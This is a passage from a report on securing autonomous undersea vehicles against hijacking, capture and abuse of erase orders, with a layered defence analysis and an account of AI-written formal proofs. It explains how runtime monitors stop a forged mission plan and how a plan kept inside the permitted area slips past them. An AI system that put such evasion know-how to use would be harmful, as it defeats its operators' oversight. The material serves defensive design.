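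The vehicle can wait for a person's approval before taking an irreversible action, such as firing a torpedo. This lowers *v* for a hijacker who controls only the route. However, a submerged vehicle has to make contact to get approval, and may lose its concealment or its target in the process. The approval also arrives as an order, so it needs a separate key that mission planners do not hold. Otherwise, an intruder in the command centre could approve their own request. An honest officer may still approve the wrong attack if altered software sends a false picture of the target.

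Varied software lowers *n*. Ritz and colleagues advise that a redundant motion controller should ideally come from a different development team, use a different programming language and run on different hardware. It is uncertain how independent this makes the controllers. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, partly because different programmers had made equivalent mistakes.

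The owner also pays for two teams, two sets of tests and two streams of security fixes, and Ritz and colleagues warn that the added complexity can make a vehicle less reliable. Few civilian operators could afford this. Staggering updates is cheaper. If an owner of 50 vehicles installs new software on five and waits a month before updating the rest, a poisoned update reaches only those five, provided its effects show within the month. But the other 45 also wait a month longer for genuine fixes.

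### One forged plan, layer by layer

Suppose someone replaces the pipeline company's mission plan with one that follows a telecommunications cable 30 km to the east. How far the attack gets depends on what the attacker controls.

| Defence | Intruder on the office network | Intruder using a planner's account | Intruder with the keys of both approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Rejects the plan | Accepts it once both approvers have signed | Accepts it |
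| Second approver | Not needed | Should notice the wrong route | Bypassed |
| Monitor's area limit | Not needed | Stops the plan if the approver missed it | Stops the plan |

The area limit stops even the best-equipped of these intruders, as long as the company sets it on a different computer from the one that holds the plans. Authenticated orders help if the attacker tries again during the mission, because a revised route sent by satellite has to pass the same three checks. Verified start-up does not help in this case, because the vehicle's programs are all genuine and only the plan is false.

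A cleverer attacker would keep the route inside the permitted area. The vehicle could, for example, run 200 metres to one side of the pipe so that the cameras miss a damaged section. The monitor would accept this route because it stays within every limit. Siil describes the same weakness in the resilience module, which would accept a revised tour that visited nothing, as long as it ended on time.

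One remedy is to accept only plans from a signed library that the owner prepared in advance. This suits a pipeline that the company surveys every spring, but the library soon becomes too large to manage if the jobs vary. Siil calculates that there are 325 ways to visit one or more of five sights in some order, and almost ten million for ten sights. Where a library is impractical, staff have to compare the results with the job the customer ordered. If a pipeline survey had been diverted, they would see that the pictures show no pipe, but only after the vehicle returned.

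The layers can still greatly reduce the attacker's gain. The hijacking in the earlier example had an expected gain of 0.02 × 24 = 0.48. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the signature and the second approver stop three attempts out of four, and that the area limit means the attacker can only spoil the survey, which is worth a tenth as much per hour and lasts ten hours. The gain falls to 0.005 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.005, about 1 per cent of the original. If one administrator's password gives access to the planning system, the signing device and the monitor's settings, all the layers fail together and the gain returns to 0.48.

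### What software proofs add

Signature checks, gateways and monitors are programs too, and a flaw in one may let an attacker through. Formal verification can rule out certain flaws. Developers specify exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, not just the inputs testers tried. A separate program checks the proof.

The best-known trials on vehicles used aircraft. In DARPA's HACMS programme, which began in 2012, testers first took over a small quadcopter that ran ordinary software. Researchers then rebuilt its software with verified components, including seL4, an operating-system core proven to isolate programs in separate compartments. They later used seL4 on Little Bird, an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. In 2015 testers received access to one compartment of its computer and had six weeks to break out, but they failed to disrupt the helicopter's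 operation.

This test is similar to the case of a hostile payload module on an undersea vehicle, and it is better evidence than a design that exists only on paper because skilled people tried to defeat the defence. No test of the same kind on an undersea vehicle seems to have been published.

Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. A language model that writes a faulty proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

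Within a year, AI was writing proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input below 64 MB.

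OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

A vehicle's maker could apply the method to the programs that read mission plans, acoustic messages and sonar files. An attacker who can send a malformed file to such a program may be able to exploit a memory error to run code on the vehicle. Within the limits of what it covers, a proof of this kind removes that route, which lowers *p* in the model.

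The October proofs have considerable limits. They concern a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a family of processors, and do not carry over to the same library compiled for another chip. This obstacle seems temporary, because *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete program on the much more widely used x86 processors. Each of the 239 test programs also performs one sequence of steps at a time, whereas an AUV runs many programs that exchange messages and compete for the same computer.

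Flaws can also lie outside what a proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes automated testing of a verified data-compression program. The tests found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs, as quoted by jmason.ie under the same title (2026). They did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, one of them a memory error in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

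The description may also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells verification services, but the forged plan illustrates the point. A plan-reading program proven never to crash will still read the false waypoints correctly and pass them on. A proof could also show that, if the position estimate is right, the monitor never lets the thrusters run outside the permitted area. The proof would not reveal a stolen key, a corrupt planner, a false satellite fix or a backdoor in a learned model.

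### Protecting a captured vehicle

Encryption keeps a captor from reading the vehicle's storage without the key. The vehicle needs that key to operate, so the key is usually on board. Anti-tamper hardware stores the key in a chip designed to delete it when someone opens or drills into the casing. A state laboratory with several captured vehicles may eventually get through, so owners should expect these defences to delay access rather than prevent it permanently. A month's delay is enough to protect next week's mission plan but not the design of a sonar that will be in service for 20 years.

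Alexander and Morgan suggest dividing secret algorithms among vehicles, so that each does part of the analysis and sends its results to a central location. Anyone who captured one vehicle would then get only a fragment of the algorithms. The idea suits aircraft with good radio links better than submerged AUVs.

Erasure goes further by removing the stored data. If the storage is encrypted, the vehicle only has to delete the key, which takes a moment. RMIT University's capture study suggests that designers consider whether an owner could erase a vehicle remotely after a faulty transmission or a suspected compromise. A captor can block the erase command by keeping the vehicle in a metal shed that radio signals can't reach, so the vehicle also needs a timer that deletes the key when it has been out of contact for too long.

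Choosing the delay is awkward. Suppose a vehicle reports every 12 hours for 30 days, and that 5 per cent of its reports fail for innocent reasons such as rough seas:

| Vehicle erases its key after | Chance of a needless erasure during the mission | Longest time a captor has from the last successful report |
|---|---|---|
| One missed report | 95% | 12 hours |
| Two missed reports in a row | 13% | 24 hours |
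| Three missed reports in a row | 0.7% | 36 hours |

The calculation treats each failure as independent. Storms last for days, so failures cluster and the last two percentages would be higher in practice.

When a vehicle returns after a suspicious absence, staff should quarantine it and copy its storage without starting its software, since compromised software can falsify the results of checks. They can then compare the copy with the trusted version and reinstall all software, including the firmware in sensors and modems. They may have to replace parts whose firmware they cannot read. This could take a small vehicle out of service for days, which is too long to do after every mission. Owners could reserve it for vehicles with unexplained hours in their records and do a quicker comparison on the rest.

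The owner can also make a vehicle less valuable to capture before launching it. A navy that keeps classified sensors and software off routine surveys, as RMIT recommends, loses less if every other protection fails. However, it has to maintain two versions of the vehicle, and crews may be tempted to send the more capable one on routine surveys.

### When the stop or erase order is the attack

An enemy can also use a command that disables a vehicle. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service. They sent legitimate management commands that disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems by overwriting part of their memory. The German company Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The attackers needed only brief control because they could use the owner's maintenance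 function to do the damage.

An erase order for a fleet of undersea vehicles could have the same effect. A stop order can help a thief, since a vehicle that stops and floats to the surface is easy to collect. Ritz and colleagues call this response "fail-passive" and note that the floating vehicle risks anything from a collision to total loss. Their "fail-safe" alternative is to follow a known track back to a safe starting point, or to anchor and wait for help. Returning to a point chosen before launch protects better against abuse because the attacker cannot choose the place, but it needs working navigation. A vehicle ordered to stop and surface under ice could be lost for good.

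Automatic triggers can be worse than orders, because an attacker may not need a key to set one off. Alexander and Morgan suggest that an AI system might shut down, or switch to other types of sensor, when incoming data differs sharply from the expected data. An attacker might be able to produce such data with an underwater loudspeaker. Jamming three reports in a row could also trip the erasure timer in the example.

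The easier it is for an outsider to trigger a response, the milder that response should therefore be. The vehicle might return home if its sensor data looks strange and delete its keys if it misses reports, but only someone opening the casing should trigger anything that permanently damages the hardware. If the owner keeps a copy of the keys ashore and the vehicle's locator beacon and basic navigation work without them, a false erasure ends one mission but the owner can still recover the vehicle. The command centre can also limit how many vehicles one person may erase in an hour, which keeps *n* small for this attack as well.

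A pipeline company probably should not have a remote erase order. Its survey data are worth less than the missions it would lose when the order was sent by mistake or abused, and encryption alone protects the data from most thieves. For a naval vehicle that carries classified software, losing an occasional mission is probably less harmful than letting someone capture the software.

### Which rules apply

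Four sets of rules come up most often in discussions of secure autonomous vessels. None of them was written for undersea vehicles in particular.

IEC 62443, the industrial security standard, comes closest to a practical guide. It divides a system into zones and gives each a security level based on the threat it should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. Levels 3 and 4 both cover sophisticated attacks, with moderate resources at level 3 and extensive resources and high motivation at level 4. A vehicle's guidance system might need level 4 and a camera module level 2. The standard applies to all kinds of industrial control systems, so an owner can use it for an AUV, and Ritz and colleagues based their measures for extra-large vehicles closely on it. Owners have to follow it only if a contract, a regulator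 or a classification society requires it.

The security requirements E26 and E27 are binding for many new ships. The International Association of Classification Societies, whose members inspect and certify most of the world's merchant tonnage, published them in April 2022, and a revised version applies to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024. E26 covers the ship as a whole and requires its builder and owner to identify its systems, protect them, detect incidents, respond and recover. E27 covers individual systems and equipment. The mandatory scope is mainly passenger ships and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, plus certain offshore units. Portable AUVs and even 25-metre vehicles like MUM are far outside that scope.

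The classification society DNV has partly filled the gap by adding a section on extra-large vehicles to the July 2024 edition of its rules for underwater technology. Ritz and colleagues say that a vehicle of this size needs a classification society's approval before it may legally join marine traffic. They also found that nobody had yet drawn up a list of security requirements specifically for these vehicles.

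The IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, is preparing a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships. The code concentrates on cargo ships and does not cover vehicles that work under water. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* predicted a voluntary version in 2025. That June, the IMO's safety committee moved its adoption to May 2026 and planned for a mandatory code to take effect in January 2032. The code may still affect undersea vehicles, because suppliers of controllers and command centres for autonomous ships could sell the same products to AUV makers.

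US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers some undersea vehicles, but only as weapons. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must show that a system completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, ends them or asks an operator for instructions. Those requirements resemble the fixed limits of a runtime monitor. The directive also calls for safeguards against tampering and lists cyberattacks and supply-chain infiltration among the possible causes of failure. Certain autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

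The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it excludes unarmed platforms. It would cover an American extra-large vehicle armed with a torpedo but not the same vehicle on an unarmed surveillance patrol, even though a hijacker could ram a ship with it either way. The directive's boundaries may be hard to apply in other cases too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" and calls for an update to the Pentagon's definitions. For an unarmed vehicle, the buyer has to write the security requirements into the contract, including who may test the vehicle and whether the maker must fix the problems testers find.
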